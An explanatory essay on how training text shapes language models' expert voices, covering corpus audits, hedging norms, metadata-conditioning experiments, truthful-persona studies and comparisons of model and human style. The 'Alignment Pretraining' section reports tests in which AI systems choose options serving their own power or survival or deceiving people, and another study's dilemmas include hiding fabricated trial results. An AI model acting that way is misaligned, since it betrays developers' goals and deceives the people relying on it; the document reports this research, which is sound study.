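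Training text also includes writing by machines. Myntti and colleagues' corpus has 306 billion tokens labelled as machine translation, nearly as many as discussion forums, and the model trained on them averaged only 37.4%. Newer AI-written text is harder to count because it can look like any format, and none of Wettig and colleagues' 24 formats is specific to it. Some developers seek out AI-written text. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models for personal devices, includes AI-written textbook-style content among its filter's examples of good text. Others, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note, have models rewrite web pages in Wikipedia style before training. Both practices favour tidy explanation over the way patients or nurses write.

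### The norms in papers and forums

Hedging is probably the norm that people most associate with research papers. *Some linguistic and pragmatic considerations affecting science reporting in English* explains that writers present a claim as provisional so that their peers will accept it. Bongelli, Riccioni and colleagues (2019), in *Writers' uncertainty in scientific and popular biomedical articles*, measured the share of words that fall within the scope of a marker of the writer's own uncertainty, such as "may" or "probably". The share was 9% in 12 papers from the *British Medical Journal* in 2013 and 12% in 12 health articles from the popular magazine *Discover*. *Stance markers in English medical research articles and newspaper opinion columns* likewise found more hedges in the columns than in the medical papers. So a model that hedges more when told to be a cardiologist is not necessarily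 writing more like one.

The placement and form of the hedges are more distinctive. In the 2013 papers, 69% of the hedged text was in the Discussion section, where authors interpret their findings. The papers contained one question that expressed the author's uncertainty, while the magazine articles, with a third fewer words, contained 25. Hedging also varies by date. In older papers with the same structure, from 1921 to 2007, 18% of the words were hedged. A corpus that covers a century of medicine therefore includes papers with different levels of caution. The samples are small, and individual papers from 2013 ranged from 4% to 15%, so the averages are approximate.

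Papers also support their claims with citations, and forum members follow a looser version of the same norm. *Managing the Personal Side of Health* describes members of patient message boards who name their source ("my oncologist told me that..."), warn that everyone's experience differs, endorse good advice, and contradict bad advice. According to *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups*, members also correct false claims and point each other to reliable sources, and on Reddit they can vote good posts up the page.

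How well this peer correction works varies widely. On one breast cancer mailing list in early 2005, only 10 of 4,600 messages were false or misleading, and other members pointed out seven of them. Dhatariya (2006), in *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*, objected that breast cancer is common and widely covered, and reported seeing far more ignorance about rarer conditions, though only from personal experience. *The "Loci" of Misinformation and Its Correction* reports much worse results in online mental health communities. About 26% of the 1,534 statements contained misinformation, and there was roughly one correction for every five of those. Among statements that offered factual advice, 57% contained misinformation. Moderators were wrong about as often as ordinary members, but corrections made up 18% of their statements, compared with 4.9% of members'.

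A model trained on a forum thread with an error and its correction learns to predict both, so it can learn the norm of correcting errors along with many wrong answers. The votes that help human readers tell right answers from wrong ones may be lost when developers reduce a page to plain text.

### The norms in manuals and transcripts

Manuals, like the invented one for clinic staff, state their norms outright and can attach conditions to them ("If it comes and goes..."). A model could learn from such text to put the urgent check first, say when each step applies and include prohibitions. But most instructions on the public web are about other subjects. Wettig and colleagues' examples of tutorials include cooking recipes and do-it-yourself guides. A model could easily know what a protocol looks like without having seen a particular hospital's protocol.

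Transcripts can show turn-taking, which papers and manuals do not. The doctor in the invented consultation asks whether the pain eases with rest and waits for the answer before asking about the arm and jaw. In published interviews and podcasts, however, the journalist usually asks the questions and the cardiologist explains. If most of the cardiologists in a model's training transcripts are being interviewed, the model may learn an expert who talks at length rather than one who finds out what is wrong. Transcripts of real consultations would correct this, but they are confidential and seldom appear on the web.

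### Expertise that the corpus lacks

Medical records, most legal advice, internal incident reports and telephone calls to a clinic are private for the same reason. Specialists do much of their work in these documents and conversations, and the language differs from what they publish. A cardiologist's note to a colleague may consist of six abbreviations and a dose. The web has plenty of cardiologists' conclusions but far fewer of the notes and conversations that led to them.

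Some skills are never written down. A nurse may notice from a caller's breathing that something is wrong but be unable to say exactly what the sign was. Other knowledge is visual. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) looked at the kinds of page that older filters removed most often and found many that had probably relied on pictures, with only product names and specifications left as text. A lesson on reading heart tracings would be similarly incomplete without the tracings.

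Lucy and colleagues also show how filtering affects different occupations. They matched 10.3 million websites with the descriptions on their "about" pages and ran ten filters over them, including copies of filters used for several well-known models. A copy of GPT-3's filter, set to keep only the highest-scoring tenth of all pages, kept 38% of those by news correspondents and 34% of those by historians. When set to remove only the lowest-scoring tenth, it removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors. A filter that favoured text like Wikipedia's removed 20% of the pages by dental assistants at the same setting. Pages from less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, although the relationship was small.

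In low-scoring occupations, pages that used more of the trade's vocabulary scored no higher, and sometimes lower, so they were no more likely to survive filtering. In occupations that a filter already favoured, such pages scored higher. These filters date from 2020 to 2023, and newer ones may score pages differently. Both the study and the corpus leave out people who don't have a website.

The gaps are wider in languages with less text online. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus for training models in Somali, is roughly 60% news and blogs and 40% general web pages, with under 1% from Wikipedia. It contains no conversational text, and its documentation lists the writers' demographics as unknown and impossible to recover. A model trained on it would have few examples of how a Somali-speaking doctor talks to a patient.

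Developers can fill some gaps by licensing journals and records or by paying specialists to write new material. Audits of web crawls don't count this material, and Lucy and colleagues point out that the makers of prominent commercial models often don't document their data in detail. For those models, the shares found by Wettig and colleagues and by Myntti and colleagues are at best a guide to the public part of the training text.

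## Training experiments with labelled sources

One simple way to test how training text shapes a model is to add a source label, such as its web address, to the start of each document and leave the rest unchanged. The label gives the model information about the author that it would otherwise have to infer from the writing.

The idea goes back to CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues described in 2019. As Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, CTRL's developers put a "control code", such as the name of the source, before each training document. A user could then begin a prompt with the same code to get text of that kind. People use role prompts for the same purpose, but in plain English and usually with a model trained without such codes.

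### Web addresses as labels

Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, each document starts with a line that gives the website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels, so that the model also learns to work without them. The loss covers only the document's tokens, so the model learns to use the domain name when predicting the text but isn't trained to predict the domain name itself.

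A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. An otherwise identical model trained without labels averaged 55.7% and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data required by a third. The gains at other model sizes were smaller, from 0.2 points at 600 million parameters to 0.6 points at 3 and 8 billion. The final unlabelled stage was essential, since a model trained with labels throughout scored only 50.3% when the test questions came without them.

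Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment. To estimate how much chance affected the scores, they repeated the last tenth of a standard run with three different sets of documents, and the average score varied by about 0.1 points. This probably understates the variation between full runs, because the three runs shared their first nine tenths. Scores on individual benchmarks also moved in both directions, rising 5.2 points on one science test and falling 1.6 points on questions about social situations.

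The most surprising result was that the model did just as well (56.7%) when a random string replaced each address, although a string like "7dsjuj3a-olp0" contains no information about a website. Apparently the label helped by showing which documents belonged together. Labels that kept only the ending of the address, such as "org", were too coarse and gave 56.2%. This fits the mixture formula, in which z has to separate the sources but doesn't have to name them. Names matter later, when somebody wants to ask for a particular source.

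### Steering the model with an address

Once a model has learned what kind of text follows each web address, a user can put an address in front of a question. Gao and colleagues tried this on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, with no worked examples in the prompt. The MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after www.factmonster.com (a trivia site) and 53.6% after boards.4chan.org (an anonymous message board known for offensive posts). The network was the same each time, so the 7.3-point difference between the two addresses came from the change of address.

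Most of that gap comes from the gain with the trivia site's address, since the 4chan address lowered the score by only 1.1 points. The same model reached 63.8% with no address when it was given five worked examples before the question. So the trivia site's address may have helped partly by indicating that a quiz question and its answer would follow, rather than by selecting a better-informed author.

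Gao and colleagues also ran a comparison that matters more for role prompts. They made up a suitable web address for each of the ten benchmarks, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and gave the same addresses to both models. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the standard model's rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%. A cue seems to work much better if training has systematically paired such cues with the text they describe.

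An ordinary base model's training does not pair "You are a cardiologist" with text in this way. This evidence therefore suggests that the prompt should do little for correctness in such a model, even if the training text contains plenty of good cardiology. The evidence is thin, because it rests on a 0.4-point difference between two single models. Standard models also respond somewhat to web addresses. Starting from en.wikipedia.org made both models' text less toxic, though the effect was stronger in the MeCo model. Gao and colleagues did not study post-training, which can supply the missing pairing.

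### A replication that failed

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tried MeCo on a model of similar size (1.5 billion parameters) with 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the corpus produced by the educational filter. They could not reproduce the gains. With five worked examples before each question, the MeCo model and the standard model both averaged 46.7%. Without examples, the MeCo model scored half a point lower. Fan and colleagues suggest that the different corpus, model and testing software may explain why their results differed.

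Addresses did help in their own version of the method, which used each page's full address instead of only the website's name and mixed in unlabelled documents throughout training. Tested with five examples, this model averaged 47.8%, and it matched the standard model's 100-billion-token score after only 60 billion tokens. Without examples, it was barely ahead, at 46.9% against 46.7%. Labels for educational quality, or for Wettig and colleagues' 24 topics and 24 formats, did not speed up training.

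A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain both results. The researchers split the address into the website's name, which gave 47.2%, and the rest, which gave 46.9%. The full address gave 47.7%. The end of an address often contains the page's title, so a full address reveals something about the content as well as the source. The model can also copy words from the address, which may be why training loss fell so quickly.

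The topic and quality labels had failed because they were too coarse. When the researchers replaced the three quality levels with a two-digit score, the model again matched the standard one after 60 billion tokens. With free-form descriptions of topic and format written by another language model, it needed 80 billion. Adding the two-digit score to the address brought no lasting gain. If expert voices work the same way, a label such as "health, academic writing" would be of limited use because it groups cardiologists with nutritionists and dentists.

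*Beyond URLs* also reports a more direct test of voice, in which probes were trained on the models' internal states to identify which of 13 authors had written a *Guardian* article. The probes did best on models trained with full addresses or fine topic labels, and worst on the standard model. This suggests that labels helped the models represent writing style, although authors who cover different subjects are also easier to tell apart.

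### Turning up the effect of a label

Labels that don't speed up training can still steer what the model writes. Fan and colleagues used a technique called classifier-free guidance, which comes from image generation. A network gives each candidate token x a raw score s, and a later step converts the scores into probabilities. Guidance computes the scores twice, with and without the label, and combines them:

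score(x) = s(x | text) + γ × [s(x | text, label) − s(x | text)].

The part in square brackets is the difference that the label makes to the token. If γ (gamma) is 0, the label has no effect, and if γ is 1, the result is ordinary conditioning on the label. Values above 1 exaggerate the label's effect. In terms of probabilities, the method multiplies p(x | text) by

[p(x | text, label) / p(x | text)]^γ

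and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

In the invented "dyspnoea" example, the role cue alone raised the word's probability from 3.2% to 14.2%. If all other continuations count as a single token, guidance raises it to 27% with γ = 1.5 and to 45% with γ = 2. Unlike ordinary conditioning, guidance can exceed the cardiologists' rate of 30%, so it may produce a caricature that uses a profession's vocabulary more often than its members do.

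Fan and colleagues gave their models 50 unfinished passages on health and 50 on history. GPT-4o graded the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. These are the average grades with labels for the matching topic and for the format "knowledge article":

| | No label | Label, γ = 1 | Label, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, model trained with labels | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
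| Health, standard model | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.66 |
| History, model trained with labels | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 |
| History, standard model | 5.19 | 5.95 | 6.04 |

As with MeCo, models that had seen such labels in training responded most strongly to them, except that with a quality score as the label, the standard model did better on history (7.04) than the model trained with scores (6.45). The last column also has an advantage, since the researchers chose γ = 1.5 after comparing the judge's grades at several values. A combined grade can't show whether more of the statements were true.

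The examples suggest that the label's effect on answer quality varied. Without a label, one model completed "Common causes of balance problems in older people include" with a vague answer that listed falls as a cause. With guidance toward health articles, the same model gave a much better answer, naming changes in the inner ear, medication, stroke and Parkinson's disease. But another model, given the address of a medical news site as its label, continued "Paris is known for" with 150 years of medical excellence and credited the city with discovering insulin and X-rays. Researchers in Toronto discovered insulin, and Röntgen discovered X-rays in Würzburg. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 4, a model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

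### When labels make inference worse

Labels also have a drawback, as Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They generated artificial text from 32 grammars. Each grammar combined five choices, each between two sets of rules, and a label could reveal none, one, three or all five of the choices. Half of the training sequences had the label, and the rest had blanks in its place. They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sequence and checked whether the model continued it grammatically.

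Given five-token prompts, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 7% for the model whose labels revealed three choices and 0% for the one whose labels revealed all five. With ten tokens, the rates were 83%, 88% and 74%, respectively. With longer prompts, the labelled models did about as well as the unlabelled one or slightly better. Probes showed a similar pattern. After five tokens, the models trained with rich labels had almost no usable information about which grammar the prompt came from.

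Higuchi and colleagues explain this by applying the mixture formula to labels instead of author types. Labels make it easier to learn how text from each source continues, but a model that can read the source off a label gets less practice at working out the weights, p(z | context), from the text alone. The model benefits from what it has learned about each source when the prompt is long enough to make the source easy to infer, but it can't infer the source from a short prompt.

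This would explain why Fan and colleagues saw gains only with five examples before each question. But in their tests on real text, short prompts removed the benefit of addresses without making the model much worse than the standard one. A website's name determines far less of a document than a complete description of its grammar does, so real labels may weaken inference less. The risk is greatest when someone types a single line about chest pain into a model that relies on labels.

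### Do accurate authors have a voice in common?

Source labels identify individual websites, but an archetype has to cover many authors. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) studied one possible grouping, authors who tend to be right. No author is right about everything, so a model can't learn what is true by following a single source. They hypothesize that accurate authors resemble one another in other ways, such as writing formally or agreeing on certain facts, and that a model uses these shared features to group them into a "truthful persona". The model could then treat a new statement as likely to be true because of the sort of author who would make it.

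They tested this on Alpaca, a small instruction-trained model that is weak by present standards, using questions from TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions on which the "Professor Smith" prompt had raised truthfulness. In the first experiment, they gave Alpaca a question and used a probe of its internal state to predict whether its answer would be true, before it had written any of the answer. The probe reached an F1 score of about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds.

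The state can't contain information about an answer that doesn't exist yet, so the probe must have been using something in the question. Joshi and colleagues think it was probably the question's style or a false assumption in it. The subject alone doesn't explain the result, since the probe also did better than guessing within five of the six largest question categories.

In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Alpaca, training it further on a small set of examples. They used 80% of the questions, paired with true answers, and tested the model on the remaining 164, which were factually unrelated to the training questions. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help with a question about climate. Yet the share of true answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. After training on the same number of ordinary quiz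 questions from two other sets, the model gave true answers only 24% and 38% of the time, so practice at answering questions did not cause the improvement.

Those percentages come from an automatic judge. When the researchers graded the answers themselves, the rise was still large, from 32% to 58%. But the model may simply have learned to say "no", which is often the right answer because many of the questions contain a false assumption. To check this, they tested 83 questions about misconceptions from a different collection. The share of true answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error of about 11 points, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that falsehood carries over to new questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that truth does.

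The third experiment tested whether this depends on how the authors in the training text are grouped. Joshi and colleagues invented several arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1. Each equation in the training text began with its author's name. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings of all the operators, and others nearly always used the false ones. In another version, every author was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap.

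The researchers then tested the model on equations attributed to authors who had never used the operator in training. In the version with a consistently truthful group, a truthful author's equations came out true and an untruthful author's came out false. In the version without one, even the most truthful author's equations came out false. The model had apparently treated this author like the most similar one in its training text, who was wrong about that operator. The training text included the true meaning of every operator in both versions, but the model applied it to the right authors only when the text also included a group of consistently accurate authors.

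Probes also found both answers in the network's last layer. For one untruthful author, they recovered the true result in 93% of equations and the false one in 96%, compared with 48% and 25% for the results of unrelated operations. The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one that matches the author. If large models do the same with medical questions, a role prompt could change which answer appears without adding any knowledge.

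The arithmetic experiment was an easier test of the hypothesis than real text would be, because every equation carried its author's name, true and false answers were equally easy to compute, and the truthful authors agreed on nearly everything. The work on Alpaca also does not establish which features distinguish the accurate authors, and they might be superficial. For example, accurate medical writing often has a formal tone, but fraudulent clinics can adopt it too.

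Later work tested a more explicit mark of reliability. Gao and colleagues describe an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who trained models on a mixture of artificial biographies and unrelated text. The models memorised more of the biographies when a special token came before each one. According to Higuchi and colleagues, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that tags for reliable sources led models to prioritise information from those sources during fine-tuning. These results support the idea that models can use a common mark to select which sources to learn from, although in these experiments the researchers added the mark themselves.

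### Writing a character into the training text

Researchers can also add text that describes or demonstrates the character they want, instead of labelling existing authors. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for the AI assistant in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face a difficult choice and behave either well or badly. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction.

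They tested the models on 4,174 two-option questions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, and the rest, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The figures are the share of misaligned choices, which serve the AI's own power or survival or deceive people, before any post-training:

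| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The 9% partly measures how well the model learned the scenarios, since each question had about 2,800 matching documents. The 6% is better evidence of a general change. Examples of good behaviour also worked better than removing AI from the text, which left the model with almost no examples of AI behaviour to learn from.

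Most of these documents are about AI systems rather than written by them. So what other people write about a kind of character can affect what a model does when a prompt names that character, as "You are an AI assistant" did here. Hospital dramas and newspaper profiles may likewise influence the response to a prompt that names a cardiologist, alongside cardiologists' own papers. But doctors have written far more about their own work than AI systems had about theirs, so other people's descriptions probably have less effect in their case.

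The difference remained after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unaltered model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, while the model trained with well-behaved examples made them 9% of the time. The examples also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45%. Questions with two options are a crude measure of conduct, and Tice and colleagues could train only one model for each condition.

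Minder and colleagues compared early and late training on values using Synthetic Persona Pretraining, a method in which the character comments on the training text in the first person. They added comments to 51 million documents, about a tenth of the total. In each comment, which followed a special assistant marker, the character judged the preceding text against 35 written principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so that the character would also appear where nothing was wrong.

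The timing of the comments made a large difference on one test, a set of moral dilemmas in which an AI can take a risky option, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial. In models with 3 billion parameters, including comments from the start of training raised the score by about 18 points compared with no comments, while adding the same comments near the end did not improve it. At 1.7 billion parameters and with a fifth as much training text, including comments from the start raised the score by only about 2 points. However, late comments worked at least as well as early ones at helping models resist users who try to trick them into giving harmful answers.

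Tice and colleagues got a different result on timing. When they added their documents only in the last 1% of base training, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. Their documents showed AI systems in situations much like the test. Most of Minder and colleagues' comments were about ordinary web pages, and the model had to extend the principles to dilemmas it had never seen. That kind of generalisation may take longer to learn. With so few training runs, chance could also explain some of the disagreement.

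The form of the comments also mattered. In smaller-scale tests, models trained with third-person comments followed the principles little better than models trained without comments. A model may therefore learn a character's conduct better from the character's own words than from someone else's judgments, though Tice and colleagues' results show that descriptions can work when they are about the right kind of character.

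Even a well-learned character had little effect on the dilemmas unless post-training connected it to the assistant. The benefit depended on writing the example answers in post-training in the character's own style. Using the original answers to the same questions removed most of it, and repeating the special marker made little difference. With the connection in place, the assistant also showed behaviour that the examples didn't contain. When Minder and colleagues removed every example that cited a particular principle, the assistant still cited that principle about 21% as often as after full post-training, while the model without comments never did.

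## How closely the output matches real experts' style

Results on how well models match experts' style depend on whether the output is compared with a genre, a profession or an individual. Models imitate genres well and individuals badly, and there is limited evidence on professions. A model can imitate research abstracts without capturing how cardiologists' abstracts differ from statisticians', and it can capture that difference without matching any particular cardiologist's style.

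### How to measure a signature

The linguist Douglas Biber's method starts with a program that labels the grammar of a text and counts several dozen features, such as passives and past-tense verbs. Features that rise and fall together form a dimension. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are common in stories and rare in contracts, so both belong to a dimension of narrativity. A text's score on a dimension is

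score = Σ z(features that go with it) − Σ z(features that go against it),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a feature's rate differs from the average text's.

Burrows's Delta uses only the most frequent words, most of which are words like "the" and "but" that say little about the subject. For texts A and B and n such words,

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|.

A small Delta suggests the same author.

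Classifiers can find patterns that nobody has listed in advance. Authorship attribution uses them to pick the most likely writer from a set of candidates, and authorship verification uses them to decide whether the same person wrote two texts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) used a verification network that turns each text into a list of numbers. The distance between two lists measures the difference in style. For Amazon reviews, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. A cut-off of 0.265 separated the two groups best.

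### A worked example with hedges

Suppose that 40,000 words from cardiologists' discussion sections contain 320 hedges, and 25,000 words by a model in the cardiologist's role contain 300. The rates are 8 and 12 per 1,000 words, so the model hedges 1.5 times as often, even though the counts are similar. If hedges occur independently, the standard error of each rate is the square root of the count, divided by the length in thousands of words, which gives 0.45 and 0.69. The difference of 4 is almost five times the combined standard error of 0.83, so it is very unlikely to be chance. In one 500-word passage from each source, the same rates would give 4 hedges and 6, a difference that could easily be chance.

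Comparing raw word counts can be badly misleading when the texts differ in length. Casal, Stewart and Windsor (2025), in *“It is important to consult” a linguist*, compared human experts' answers to 1,237 medical questions with four sets of ChatGPT answers. In the grammatical pattern they studied, the experts used the verb "consult" 35 times and ChatGPT used it 714 times. But ChatGPT had written about 14 times as many words, so its rate per word was only about 1.5 times the experts'. The wording around the verb differed much more. ChatGPT wrote "consult a healthcare" followed by "professional" or a similar word 368 times. At the same rate per word, the experts would have written it about 27 times, but they never did, instead writing things like "consult cardiologist as soon as possible".

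The choice of word list also affects the results. *SciZoom* (2026) uses a list of ten hedges, and *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) uses a list of 57. Neither method accounts for how a word is used in its sentence, so both count a hedge inside a quotation as the author's own.

Perhaps for this reason, studies disagree about whether models hedge too much or too little. In SciZoom's machine-learning abstracts, hedges fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that hedging also fell in AI, statistics and quantitative biology, but rose in medical preprints. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a persuasion experiment in which people hedged about 40% more often than models.

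In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) distinguishes hedges that point to some evidence from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without making clear what is in doubt. In 75 essays by four models, performed hesitancy was twice as common as in essays by human experts and non-experts. The prompts included an instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have encouraged performed hesitancy. Even if a model matched cardiologists' overall rate of hedging, it could still put the hedges where they give the reader no information.

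### Genre, before and after post-training

The most thorough grammatical comparison is *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024; published in PNAS in 2025). They took 12,000 human texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, blogs and speech, and gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each, with instructions to continue in the same style. They then compared each continuation with the human author's next 500 words. They excluded any text that at least one model refused or failed to continue, which left 8,290.

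GPT-4o differed most from human writers. The examples in this table are invented:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "The pain eased, *suggesting* angina." | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That it eased* is reassuring." | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization (a noun made from another word) | "evaluation", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
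| Phrasal coordination | "rest and medication" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The artery was widened." | about half |

These features make prose dense and noun-heavy, and GPT-4o wrote this way even when continuing informal text. It also used some words far more often than people do. For example, "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs, at 155 times the human rate.

Reinhart and colleagues tested Llama 3 both as a base model and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. The base versions used most features at nearly human rates. The tuned versions wrote more like GPT-4o, and the larger models were no closer to human style than the smaller ones. Random forests, a type of classifier that can use combinations of features, typically distinguished a given model's text from human text with 93–98% accuracy. A simpler classifier that only adds up the features did about as well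 on the post-trained models but was only about 75% accurate on the base ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The training text therefore can't fully explain the noun-heavy style, because the same network wrote much more like a person before instruction tuning.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) reports a similar result for 16 models, using Biber's dimensions. Because human writers' style drifts too, the researchers scaled each model's shift by the normal variation between the first and second parts of a human text. The base version of Llama 3.1 differed from the human continuation by about as much as the two parts of a human text differ from each other. In Czech, where models have much less training text, no model came close to that level, and the best model's shift was about as large as those of the worst models in English.

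Post-training changes some genres more than others. When Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a less heavily tuned version, fiction had shifted considerably on the first two dimensions, while news and academic writing had hardly shifted. A model's research-paper voice may therefore change less in post-training than its storytelling voice. The voice of the doctor in the invented consultation may be especially likely to change, because it uses "you" so often. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays people wrote with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays written without them.

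In both large comparisons, the models had about 500 words of the real text to continue, so the results show what a model can do with a good sample. Milička and colleagues also tested the long system prompt that begins "You are ChatGPT". It changed GPT-3.5's style a lot, and by a fairly similar amount across genres. The output was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to that of GPT-3.5 with a short prompt. Instructions placed before the text can therefore change a model's grammar, although this prompt contained much more than a role.

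### A profession within a genre

Professions differ in style even when they write in the same genre. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to judge articles from different journals and found the weakest claims in the humanities and social sciences and the strongest in formal sciences. A model that had learned only the average abstract would write claims that were too weak for formal sciences and too strong for the humanities and social sciences.

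Casal and colleagues' data also include 3,932 questions about finance, which allows a rough comparison of two professions. In phrases made up of a verb and its object, the medical experts' most common verbs were "take" and "use", while the financial experts favoured "have", "make" and "pay". ChatGPT's verbs also changed with the field. It had no role prompt, so the question alone was enough to change them, as the mixture formula would predict. But "manage" and "maintain" were among GPT-4o's 15 most common verbs in both fields, and neither was among the human experts' top 15 in either field. The model seems to use some managerial language of its own in both.

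The medical answers also differed in length, with the experts averaging 92 words and GPT-4o 462. The experts sometimes ended with "take care regards", which ChatGPT never wrote. This sign-off may be a habit of the website they were writing for, and few patients would mind its absence in a letter from a clinic.

Human readers may not notice when a model imitates a professional genre. Casal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment where applied linguistics researchers couldn't reliably tell AI-written abstracts from published ones. The model had worked from summaries of each paper's sections, so it didn't have to invent any findings. Software finds more differences, but sometimes only slight ones. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a statistical model built to separate human scientific writing from model-modified versions reached an AUC of 0.65. AUC measures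 how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) found systematic grammatical differences between real *New York Times* articles and imitations by six models.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of naming a profession. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) comes closer, with a small test of 100 topics in each of three roles. It measured verb diversity, which is higher when a text repeats its verbs less. Texts in a "PhD" role scored higher than those in a "child" role, as one would expect (0.948 against 0.764). But a general sample of human writing scored only 0.572. That sample was not written by children or PhDs, so it doesn't provide a target score for either role, but children are unlikely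 to vary their verbs more than the average writer. The role seems to have adjusted the model's usual style without replacing it.

Many role prompts describe the style they are supposed to test. One prompt in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) gives the model the role of a graduate student "with a tendency to hedge everything". If the model hedges more, it has followed an instruction, so the result can't show what it associates with graduate students. A better experiment would compare four conditions: no cue, the words "You are a cardiologist", several real cardiology abstracts, and both the role and the abstracts. It would then measure how closely the style of the output in each condition matches other abstracts by cardiologists and abstracts by, say, kidney specialists.

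### One person

An ordinary person's name is useless as a role prompt, because the model has learned no voice for it. Researchers therefore supply samples. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, took texts by 400 everyday authors and asked models to write new versions from short summaries, with or without five samples of the author's other writing. An attribution classifier then picked the five likeliest authors. The table gives the percentage of texts for which the real or imitated author was among the five:

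| | News | Email | Forums | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts by the author | 94.9 | 79.8 | 89.7 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples | 92.2 | 59.6 | 35.6 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no samples | 87.7 | 28.9 | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The model scored very high on news articles, but it scored nearly as high without any samples of the journalist's writing. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, and the summary reveals the subject. For emails and blogs, samples roughly doubled the score, but it remained far below the score for real texts. Using ten samples instead of two made little difference. Samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitation worse, perhaps because they showed less of the author's range.

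Newer models, from late 2025, did no better in Gupta and Ishihara's test. Each model received three reviews by one person and tried to imitate that person in a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the person's reviews was below 0.265. The researchers had chosen 100 reviewers whose own reviews were all closer to one another than that, so a genuine review would have passed. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded, while Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in 1.5% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%. Detailed advice about style made little difference for most models.

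Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. Its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples when the prompt was simple, and still contained 690 when the prompt forbade copying. Two sets of reviews by the same human authors had only 58 exact matches with each other.

The samples contain enough information to identify a writer, since the verification software can usually match two reviews by the same person. The model must therefore have trouble either picking up the writer's style or reproducing it. Bullet-point notes give a weaker hint of style and help even less. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found no sign that people's notes carried their personal style into a model's draft.

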